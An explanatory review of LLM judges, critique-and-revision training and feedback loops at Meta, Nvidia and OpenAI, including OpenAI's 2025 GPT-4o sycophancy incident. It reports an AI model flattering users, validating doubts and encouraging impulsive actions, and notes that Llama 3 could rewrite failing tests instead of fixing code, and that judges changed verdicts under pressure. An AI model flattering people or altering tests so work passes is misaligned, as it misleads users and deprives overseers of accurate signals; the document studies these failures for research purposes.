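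*Judge Reliability Harness* tests whether LLM judges give the same verdict when a text changes in ways that should not matter. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, used it on four judges and four benchmarks, and no judge was reliable on all of them. The table gives the average share of verdicts that were as expected on PERSUADE, HarmBench and FORTRESS. On PERSUADE, judges score student essays from 1 to 6, and on HarmBench and FORTRESS they decide whether an answer is harmful or helps with misuse.

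| Change to the text | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same text again) | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Layout only (three tests) | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 43% | 77% | 65% |

The *Judge Reliability Harness* paper concludes that layout changes, such as extra blank lines, reduce judges' reliability more than paraphrases do. That holds for HarmBench but not for FORTRESS. On the essays, judges did about as badly when given the same text again, unchanged, so layout may not be the cause. Most tests used only ten texts per benchmark, and a six-point scale leaves more room for mismatches than a yes-or-no verdict. The evidence is firmer that a judge's reliability on one task is a poor predictor of its reliability on another.

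LLM judges also changed their choice when Wu explicitly pressured them to, with the median judge doing so 91% of the time. A pipeline that lets a model argue with its judge would be vulnerable to this.

### Panels of judges

A developer might have several models vote to try to cancel out these biases. Kohli (2026) measured how much this helps in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine judges from seven model families. In the main test, the judges labelled 1,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task used in WANLI. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

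If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ̄ (unrelated to the keep rate φ), the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄).

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6.

A panel of nine language models acting as judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Changing the wording or raising the temperature made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Using models from different companies helped little, since the three most similar pairs each combined models from two companies.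 On a separate test with pairs of answers, the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent votes, and all nine judges favored the first answer although they were told to ignore position.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. That comparison favours people, because any bias shared by most of the 100 annotators counted as correct.

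Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon (2026) argue in *SynthAVE* for using panels of model judges. They checked 12,726 synthetic product descriptions, each labelled by whether the text supported a claim such as "colour: silver", contradicted it or left it open. Seven models with three prompts each gave 21 votes, equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The majority vote still outperformed every individual judge and agreed with the final labels 95.0% of the time.

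This figure is partly circular. When the panel agreed with the original label, the team accepted that label without human review, so the panel automatically counted as right and any judge that dissented counted as wrong. Experts reviewed only the 1,416 cases where the panel and the original label differed. They sided with the panel in 786 (56%), with the original label in 470 and with neither in 160.

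An audit in which an expert checked 400 accepted labels and overturned 12 gives stronger support. None of the 12 came from the 100 cases where all 21 votes agreed, which suggests an error rate below about 3% for unanimous votes. That is much lower than Kohli's 9.1%, probably because a product description usually settles whether an item is silver.

A panel also protects a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. In Kohli's tests, the best judge was Qwen3-32B on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another, and identifying it required human labels. More complex ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) point out in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* that these methods can also need many more human labels for calibration with each added judge.

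### Safety scores for voice agents

LLM judges can match human raters on one measure and differ widely from them on another for the same conversation. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) of Sprinklr, a customer-service software company, compared three trained annotators with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 customer-service conversations.

People and model judges gave similar scores for how efficiently an agent used its turns, but they differed most on safety. In one set of telecom conversations, the main annotator's average score for the safe handling of irreversible actions was 0.98, while the ratios in the paper imply scores of about 0.18 from GPT-4.1 and 0.16 from GPT-5. Across all telecom settings, the human safety scores were 3.1 to 6.1 times the model judges' scores, compared with 1.1 to 1.8 times in retail.

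All three annotators gave high safety scores in telecom, so the gap does not come from one unusual person. It is less clear that the annotators were right. Some of their safety recall scores were above 1, which is impossible for a share, so at least some of the human data is faulty. Developers should find out why the scores differ so much before using either judge to filter such conversations for safety.

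### Toxicity filters and minority groups

Blocklists and toxicity classifiers remove text that might offend. A blocklist can't distinguish an insult from a discussion of that insult. A classifier can make a similar mistake if its training data includes a group's name mostly in abusive examples.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested several ways of reducing language models' toxic output, including filtering the training data with a toxicity classifier. Automatic toxicity scores improved, but the models became worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects, a loss the scores did not reflect. After the strongest measures, human raters often disagreed with the classifier when it still gave a text a high toxicity score.

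LLM judges may avoid some of these mistakes because they can consider context, but they make others. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that LLM annotators drifted towards neutral labels on a contested political task. A filter with this bias would label some strong opinions as neutral without favouring either side, and an overall accuracy score could hide the error. The paper also cites evidence that the biases of LLMs on hate speech differ in structure from those of human annotators, so methods designed for human noise may not correct them.

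Performance varies across languages. On a factual task in four widely used languages (Spanish, French, Italian and German), the Amazon panel agreed with the final labels 94–96% of the time. In the example from *Relic*, a reward model preferred unsafe answers in Bodo. A filter that works in a standard language needs separate tests on dialects and on languages with little training data.

### One model checking another

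Human audits are slow, so some teams check a model judge by comparing its verdicts with another model's. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) generated 4,413 records of AI agents delegating work to other agents and used GLM-5.2 to judge them, keeping 2,871 as training data. On a random sample of 100 records, GLM-5.2 and GPT-6 Sol gave the same overall verdict 91% of the time.

Two judges that each kept 65% of the records at random would agree about 55% of the time. If GPT-6 Sol also kept about 65%, Cohen's kappa was about 0.80, which is high. The result shows that replacing one judge with the other would change few decisions.

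The judges' agreement on 91 records doesn't show how many decisions were right, because the comparison included no human labels. If both judges were wrong about the same 15 records, they would still agree on 91, but each would be right on only 76 to 85. Kohli's results make such shared errors plausible. GLM-5.2 also generated the records it judged, so a bias toward its own style could have affected what it kept, and GPT-6 Sol might share some of that bias.

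As a separate check, the researchers replaced the judge's selection with a random one. The trained models performed worse downstream, so the filter was useful even if its accuracy is unknown. A small human audit, like the one by Tang and colleagues, would help find the errors that both models miss.

### Better raters and better judges

Supporters of human rating can reply that many of these audits tested people under poor conditions. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and a trained group of knowledgeable annotators as a partial remedy. Training and pay were not enough in the study by Wen and colleagues, who trained and tested their evaluators and paid up to twice as much for correct answers on reading questions, and more than that on programs. More time probably matters more, since the correct answers to the same reading questions came from groups of three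 to five people with no time limit. The Skywork project found that search engines and other tools also help. None of these studies varied pay alone, so they can't show how much higher pay would improve labels.

The case for automated filters is strongest on objective tasks. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) cites several studies in which LLMs matched or beat crowd workers at jobs such as finding names in a text. Developers can also retrain a filter, which is harder with a changing group of crowd workers. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the wordy, flattering or vague answer was marked as worse. This reduced the reward models' conflicts with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% and halved the average gap between human and model preferences for the five features, with little effect on a general benchmark.

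*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that if a reward model stops rewarding length, training may push the language model towards sycophancy or confident wording instead. It also cites a test in which two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted a longer answer.

Newer judges will probably make fewer errors than those in Kohli's panel, which included GPT-4o and other models that are no longer among the strongest, but their remaining errors may overlap just as much. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, the panel's effective number of votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9 because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

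## Experiments in which models revise text after feedback

A curator can comment on a generated text and leave the rewriting to a model. Writing a comment takes longer than giving a preference label, but it lets the curator explain what is wrong.

### Draft, critique and revision

The procedure is a loop in which a model writes a draft, a person or a model criticises it, and a model rewrites it in response. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 performs all three steps. The task is to work out how much a host will spend on gift bags for a party. She invites 16 friends, needs 0.75 bags per invited guest because a quarter of them won't come, and pays $2 per bag.

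1. In the draft, GPT-3.5 subtracts the four absent guests, which leaves 12, and then multiplies by 0.75 as well. That gives 9 bags, or $18.
2. Told to find problems with this answer, GPT-3.5 recalculates and gets 12 bags.
3. Told to improve the answer, it gives $24, which is correct.

The critique was partly wrong because it faulted the figure of 0.75 bags per guest, which the question had given. The instruction to find problems also implies that there are some. On another question, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man spends $2.50 a day on yogurt, but then reported a mistake in the calculation when given the same instruction.

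A developer can use the loop of critique and revision to improve a single answer. The model itself doesn't change, so the next question needs a new critique. The developer can also collect many revised answers, discard the drafts and critiques, and fine-tune a model on the questions and revisions. That model learns to give the better answer on the first attempt. Any bad revisions in the collection also become training examples, so they can affect more than one user.

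### People's comments as training data

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) used feedback and revision to make training data, a method they call imitation learning from language feedback. An instruction-following version of GPT-3 summarized 5,000 Reddit posts. Experienced annotators commented on the most important shortcoming of each summary, such as a missing point or a factual error. For every post, they also chose between two other summaries and wrote an ideal one, so the researchers could compare comments, choices and human-written summaries. The data and the human evaluations cost $40,000.

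The model then wrote five revisions for each comment. To pick one, the researchers asked the same model, in five wordings, whether each revision had followed the comment, and took the revision with the highest average probability of "yes". This filter was weak, as people preferred its choice to a random revision 56% of the time, compared with 65% for the longest revision.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions. Human evaluators compared its summaries of 698 new posts with summaries that people had written.

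| Source of the summary | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following model, no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on that model's summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on revisions | 31.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on revisions, best of 64 attempts | 50.8% |

Training on revisions beat training on human summaries by 2.4 percentage points. Each method's score has a standard error of 1.7, so this lead could be due to chance, although revisions also did better with smaller training sets. The result is surprising because the human summaries were generally better than the revisions. One possible explanation is that the revisions were easier to imitate, since GPT-3 gave them a higher probability than the human summaries even before training.

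The last row combines comments with preference labels. A reward model trained on the annotators' choices picked the best of 64 summaries. The 50.8% comes from a separate evaluation, so it is not strictly comparable with the other rows. Picking the best of 64 summaries from the untrained model also beat every model in the first four rows, so the preference labels may have been more useful than the comments. However, this method requires generating 64 summaries for each post.

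Scheurer and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement in the revisions came from the comments.

| Revision method | Preferred to the draft | Fixed the main fault |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Comment | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Comment, best of five revisions | 69.1% | 57.4% |

Asking for an improvement without a comment produced much of the gain in overall preference. The comment had a larger effect on whether the model fixed the fault the annotator had pointed out. A developer who measured only overall preference would have underestimated the effect of the comments.

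Small models of that period could barely use comments. On a test of removing specified offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 models (175 billion parameters) produced exactly the right sentence 36–39% of the time, while models with 6.7 billion parameters did so 6–8% of the time. The main results also cover only one round of comments and training, so they don't show what happens when models are retrained repeatedly.

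### Written principles and self-criticism

People's comments are expensive, and for some faults a general rule can replace them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used about ten written principles to train a less harmful chatbot. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that crowd workers had written to provoke harmful answers.

In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's draft recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. The model replies that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and it revises the answer to advise against it. The researchers repeat the critique and revision several times with randomly drawn principles, then fine-tune a model on the final revisions. In a second stage,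 they apply reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), again using written principles as the standard.

Harmfulness fell over successive revisions. Writing a critique first worked better than asking directly for a revision. After the second stage, crowd workers judged the model at least as harmless as models trained on human labels for harm.

Replacing the human labels also let Anthropic change which responses were rewarded. In its earlier work, crowd workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting model often refused to discuss controversial questions. With written principles, the developers could ask for explained refusals by rewriting a few sentences, without collecting new labels. But in the final comparison, they told crowd workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which favoured the new method. People still supplied the preference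 labels for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues describe their choice of principles as fairly ad hoc.

*Self-Refine* (2023) uses one model to draft an answer, give feedback on it and revise it, without further training. Each step has its own prompt, and the feedback and revision steps repeat until the result meets a stopping condition. In the paper's examples, this process makes a dull reply about table tennis more engaging and a piece of code more efficient.

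### Self-correction without outside information

Huang and colleagues tested whether a model can correct its reasoning without being told whether its first answer was right. The table shows the share of correct answers on school mathematics problems and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Test and model | First answer | After one revision | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
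| Mathematics, GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| Mathematics, Llama-2 | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Everyday knowledge, GPT-4 | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Other wordings of the critique prompt changed the size of the loss but never produced a gain. With the mildest wording, GPT-4 Turbo lost half a percentage point on mathematics, or one question in its sample of 200.

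Simple arithmetic shows why accurate models are hard to improve this way. Let a be the share of first answers that are correct, b the share of correct answers that revision spoils, and c the share of wrong answers that it fixes. The share of correct answers after revision is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c,

which is higher than a only if c/b > a/(1 − a). GPT-4 got 95.5% of the mathematics problems right at first, so it would have had to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones.

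Earlier studies had reported large gains on the same tests because they used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. The models therefore never revised a correct answer, so revision could not lower their scores. Under that rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on questions of everyday knowledge. Guessing could explain most of this rise. Each question has five options, so a model that answered wrongly and then tried two of the other four at random would find the right one half the time, which would raise the score to about 88%.

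One task in the *Self-Refine* paper was to write sentences containing all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, but the feedback step did, and the share of concepts included rose from 44% to 67% in one test. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 included 81.8% of the concepts on the first attempt and 75.1% after self-correction.

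Having several copies of a model criticise each other (debate) improved on a single answer, but so did asking the model several times and taking the most common answer (voting). With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on the mathematics problems and voting scored 88.2%.

These results are compatible with those of Constitutional AI. Huang and colleagues accept that self-correction can work for style and safety, since a model may detect an inappropriate answer more reliably than a faulty argument.

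### People who check a model's criticism

A person may be able to tell which of a model's criticisms are right when the model can't. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), evaluators found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) extended the idea to computer programs with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family.

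The researchers trained CriticGPT with RLHF, using contractors' rankings of code critiques. The contractors first planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Knowing where the bug was made it easier to tell a good critique from one that only sounded plausible.

The human reviewers in the comparison had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs. Evaluators preferred its critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs. However, it invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did.

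Contractors working with CriticGPT were given a review form that already contained its comments. They often deleted some but seldom added their own, so they mostly selected from its comments. Their reviews were much more complete than those of unaided people and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. On natural bugs, evaluators preferred them to unaided reviews 60% of the time, which is no better than CriticGPT did alone, so the benefit of adding a person was fewer invented bugs.

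CriticGPT's own balance between missed and invented bugs is adjustable. A search procedure generates many critiques and keeps the one with the highest value of

r + λn,

where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of passages the critique objects to, and λ is a number that the developer chooses. A higher λ produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and contain more false claims. McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance would produce the best training data, because they never trained a model on data from assisted reviewers.

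OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) tested CriticGPT on existing training data, having it look for problems in ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the help of the critique, and in 24% of these cases the person found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. The comparison is not quite fair, since only the 24% is limited to answers that CriticGPT had picked out. Some of the lower ratings may also be mistakes, as the paper acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel an answer after reading about an invented problem.

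On hard competition problems, critiques from an early version did not significantly help people tell a correct program from a faulty one. The reviewers had 20 minutes and could not run the code.

### Exact checks and newer models

An exact check, such as running code, gives the model information it did not have when it wrote the draft. UMass Amherst describes an early example called Baldur, in which an LLM writes a whole proof and a separate program checks it. If the check fails, the LLM receives the faulty proof and details of the error, then tries again.

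More recent reviewers can run tests. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's successor to CriticGPT, which can reason at length, read a project's entire code and run it. With this access, GPT-5 caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change. Special training improved it further.

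Trębacz and colleagues decide whether a comment is worth showing to a programmer by its expected value:

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose catching a bug would save an hour, reading and checking the comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes. The comment is worth showing if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. A style comment that would save only 4 minutes is not worth showing even if it is certain to be right. For training data, the team prefers a more sensitive checker, because false alarms there don't waste anyone's time.

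Programmers revised their code after 53% of the AI reviewer's comments on human-written changes and 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by OpenAI's Codex. These figures only roughly indicate how often the comments were right, since a programmer can follow bad advice. The reviewer and the code generator are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. The team monitors this but cannot measure it directly.

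Newer models also revise better without outside information, at least when there is an error to fix. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took answers by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to hard questions about subjects such as software and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash insert an error into each. When asked to improve the answers without being told what was wrong, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors. This does not overturn the findings of Huang and colleagues, because almost every answer contained an error, which left few correct answers to make worse, and the model that fixed the errors had also inserted them.

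### Revisions with and without user comments

Don-Yehiya and colleagues designed their study mainly to measure what a user's comment adds to a model's revision. They planted four kinds of error in the answers to 500 questions, making 2,000 faulty answers. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts lost its condition, so it would delete every account. For each error, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a short, casual comment explaining how to fix it. Two models then revised each answer twice, once with the comment and once without.

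The researchers repeated this with 1,000 comments made by real users in conversations with chatbots. They first removed comments that would not help anyone else, such as a follow-up request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had dealt with the problem.

| Answers and revising model | Fixed without a comment | Fixed with a comment |
|---|---|---|
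| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Comments helped in every case, and helped the smaller model more. Qwen3-8B is about the size of the GPT-3 models that could barely follow comments in 2023.

The evidence about human comments is weaker than it appears in the table. A model that knew the answer wrote the comments on planted errors, so those rows measure the value of a correct comment, whoever writes it. The real conversations contain human comments, but the test was whether the revision addressed the comment, which favours the model that has read it, even if the user was mistaken.

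Only two human annotators, one a specialist in code and mathematics, checked a sample of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts. Cohen's kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but 0.24 for real conversations. The annotators marked 16 of 110 planted-error samples as too unfamiliar to judge. They also reported that the answers were too detailed and covered too many fields for them to guarantee that a revision had introduced no new errors.

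Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better overall. When Gemini 3 Flash had revised planted errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the revision made without a comment 38% of the time and the one made with a comment 27% of the time, and called the rest ties. Even when only the commented revision had fixed the error, it chose that revision 55% of the time, and in real conversations it did so 34% of the time. The researchers attribute this to a preference for polished style, since revisions made without comments contained more changes to tone and layout and fewer to content.

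Humans have not confirmed these preferences. The team tried having people compare the revisions side by side, but the answers were too long and the subjects too varied for this to work. The result for planted errors is more reliable than the result for real conversations, where some of the apparent mistakes may come from unreliable verdicts on which revision had fixed the problem.

### When a person's comment is needed

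A strong model needs a comment only some of the time. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded with the comment and failed without it in about 205 of the 2,000 planted-error cases, or roughly one in ten. The same happened in 215 of the 1,000 cases with real complaints from conversations, or roughly one in five. If a person had written all of these comments, most of the work would have gone into faults that the model could fix alone.

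It is hard to predict which errors a model will need a comment to fix, and the model itself is poor at identifying them. When Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B, it recognised the corrected answer 88% of the time for errors that it could fix unaided, but 72% of the time for errors that it had needed a comment to fix. A model's critique is therefore likely to be weakest where a person's comment would help most.

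A model's critique is probably enough when a short written rule covers the fault, as in Constitutional AI, or when an exact check can confirm the result. A person's comment adds more when it supplies something the model lacks, such as what the user meant or a fact about an unfamiliar subject. The comment also has to be specific. Comments that explained how to fix a planted error raised the success rate by 9 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model, while comments that said only that the answer was wrong raised it by 3 to 10. Product ratings, such as a thumbs-down, contain no more information than a comment that says only that the answer is wrong.

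Developers who pay for comments should check whether each revision fixes the fault that the comment pointed out. If they instead keep whichever version an LLM judge prefers overall, they may discard many of the corrections they paid for.

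## Feedback loops in deployed language models

Companies that run chatbots repeat the cycle of generating, judging and retraining for months, usually with far more data than academic experiments use. Their accounts show what is workable at that scale and which faults turned up. The accounts are weaker evidence about causes, because a company usually changes several things between versions, seldom trains a comparison model without those changes, and chooses what to publish.

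### Llama 2's weekly rounds

*Llama 2* (2023) describes one such cycle in detail. Meta first fine-tuned a model on 27,540 example answers from annotators. In a sample the researchers checked, the model's answers were often about as good as the annotators', so Meta moved effort from writing answers to comparing them. Each later round had four steps.

1. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers from different versions of the model, and marked how much better it was.
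2. Meta retrained two reward models on the growing set of choices, one for helpfulness and one for safety.
3. The newest language model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best.
4. Meta fine-tuned the language model on the winning answers, and annotators began comparing the new version's output.

Meta collected new comparisons from people every week, over 1.4 million in all, and trained five successive versions of the language model. It used the comparisons to train a reward model, and this filter selected most of the training text. Meta had to keep collecting comparisons because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the language model starts writing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

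The filter matched the annotators' judgments only roughly. The helpfulness model predicted their choices 80.7% of the time when one answer was significantly better, but 54.7% when the difference was negligible. It averaged 63.2%, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4.

When Meta later added reinforcement learning, it used the safety score as the reward if the prompt was marked as risky or the score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's test set, that threshold caught 55% of unsafe answers. If it missed an unsafe answer to a prompt that nobody had marked as risky, the reward depended only on how helpful the answer seemed.

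The third version of Meta's model wrote worse rhymes than earlier versions, although the model was improving overall. Meta had been training each version only on the best answers from the version before. It then added the best answers from all earlier versions, and reports that this solved the problem. Meta gives no figures and did not establish the cause. The model may have lost variety by chance, as described in the mathematical work, since a skill that appears in few of the best answers can disappear in a round or two.

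The size of the overall improvement depended on who judged it. GPT-4 preferred the final version to ChatGPT more than 60% of the time, and Meta's reward models favoured it even more often. Human evaluators preferred the largest model in 36% of comparisons, ChatGPT in 32.5%, and neither in 31.5%, giving the model a win rate of 53% when ties are excluded. The human evaluators saw a different set of prompts, so the choice of judge may not explain the whole gap, but a developer who relied only on the reward models would have overestimated the improvement.

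### Nemotron-4 and Llama 3

A year later, Nvidia used much less human labour. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the company relied on about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half for fine-tuning and half mainly for training a reward model. Its automated pipeline produced over 98% of the data for the later stages of training.

The reward model rated each answer separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, which made it easier to tell a helpful answer from one that was merely long. The pipeline then combined the ratings into a weighted sum and dropped conversations that scored low.

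Nvidia used exact checks to label preferences wherever it could. It compared mathematics answers with known solutions, and a short program could check whether a reply had the three paragraphs that a prompt asked for. For other prompts, an LLM judge compared each pair of answers in both orders, and the pipeline kept the pair only if the judge preferred the same answer both times.

Nvidia later replaced the judge with its reward model. On the hardest conversational pairs in a public benchmark, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the judge 54%, which is little better than guessing. Versions of GPT-4 scored about 75% on the same pairs, so the result is evidence against that judge more than against LLM judges in general.

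The pipeline also generated data in rounds. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, generated the first batch. An early Nemotron trained on that batch did better than Mixtral and generated the next one. Nvidia concludes that a teacher's performance does not limit its student's. But the student was also a stronger base model, still in the middle of its initial training, so the rounds do not show how much the data contributed.

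Meta still used human raters for Llama 3, alongside automated filters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds in which annotators compared answers and could then improve the one they preferred by editing it or telling the model what to change. For each prompt the annotators had written, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers from the latest model and used a reward model to select one. Most of the data for this stage of training was model-generated.

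Some of Meta's filters were simple rules against habits such as overusing emojis or apologizing repeatedly. For general quality, an example passed if its reward-model score was in the top quarter or if Llama 3 gave it the maximum score. These two measures often disagreed. Accepting either one found the most good examples in an internal test, but it also let a bad example through if just one measure overrated it. Meta then grouped similar conversations and worked through each group in order of quality multiplied by difficulty, dropping any conversation too similar to one already kept.

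The source of feedback can matter a great deal when training models to write code. Training the largest Llama 3 model on code it had generated did not help and could make it worse. Meta then ran each generated program through automatic checks and tests, returned any error messages to the model, and kept only the conversations that ended with a passing program. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and passed after revision. But the model also wrote the tests, and when a program failed one, it could change the test instead of the program, so Meta describes the process as approximating correctness.

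Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to score answers that mixed code and prose, with one point for correctness and one for style, and kept only the answers that earned both. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate share of the hard prompts. Meta then revised some of the hardest examples until they passed, and reports that this gave the best results. This is a rare case of a large developer trying selection alone and adding correction after seeing the harm, though the paper does not give the size of the initial drop or of the improvement from revision.

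Automated selection has since become routine. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes reward models as common filters for synthetic data. The Skywork project, also from 2025, used models for most of its selection. According to Manning's *Synthetic Data*, a publisher's summary of a textbook chapter, models usually label most of the data and people handle hard or sensitive cases.

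### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI gave an unusually open account of its training after a problem with sycophancy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company fine-tunes its models on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

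On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI admitted in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer account, published on 2 May, says that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of each user, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

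Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is

(1 − w) × main score + w × click score,

where w is the weight on users' clicks. An honest answer leads a flattering one by 2 points on the main score but trails it by 3 on the click score. With w at 0.2, the honest answer leads by 1 point overall, and training favours honesty. With w at 0.5, it trails by half a point, and training favours flattery. The clicks are the same in both cases. Several small changes can have the same effect, since three that each cost the honest answer 0.4 points would wipe out a 1-point lead that any one of them would have left in place.

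OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. The model did well on automated tests, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test results and user feedback were favourable.

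### Clicks, weights and testers

Human feedback was partly to blame for GPT-4o's sycophancy, since users' clicks can favour agreeable replies. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any training on thumbs-up data risky.

OpenAI puts more of the blame on how it combined the signals. It still regards the clicks as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. On this view, the same clicks might have done no harm if they had been given less weight or combined with a stronger signal against flattery.

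The trial with users had its own weakness because it measured clicks, side-by-side choices and usage, which reflect much the same kind of approval that OpenAI had just trained the model to win. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in both training and the trial. The testers noticed something because they were instead checking whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended.

The bias therefore came from people, but the weighting and the choice of tests let it reach the public. Replacing the clicks with just any human judgement would not have fixed the problem, because the users in the trial were human too. How much each factor contributed is unknown. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the clicks.

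OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems such as sycophancy block a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to test specifically for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer interested users an early trial in some cases, and announce even subtle updates. Several of these changes return authority to a small number of people who know which problems to look for.

### Contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

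OpenAI also pays people to judge real conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, describes hundreds of contractors who read users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies. Documents Cox saw show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review.

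Contractors hired to review a model's replies read replies meant for somebody else, so they may be harder to flatter than users who click thumbs up or thumbs down. They can also explain what is wrong with a reply. But they know less than the user about what the user wanted, and may not be able to tell whether the advice worked.

The project reduces users' privacy. Contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first but acknowledges that some sensitive details get through. One person who works with the prompts doubted that users realise a contractor may be analysing their conversations.

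Hundreds of people can read only a tiny part of what ChatGPT writes. Suppose 500 contractors each read 100 conversations a day, or 250,000 in a working week. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so even at one conversation per user per week, the contractors would see fewer than 3 in every 10,000. Their ratings can improve the other conversations only if a program trained on those ratings generalises from them.

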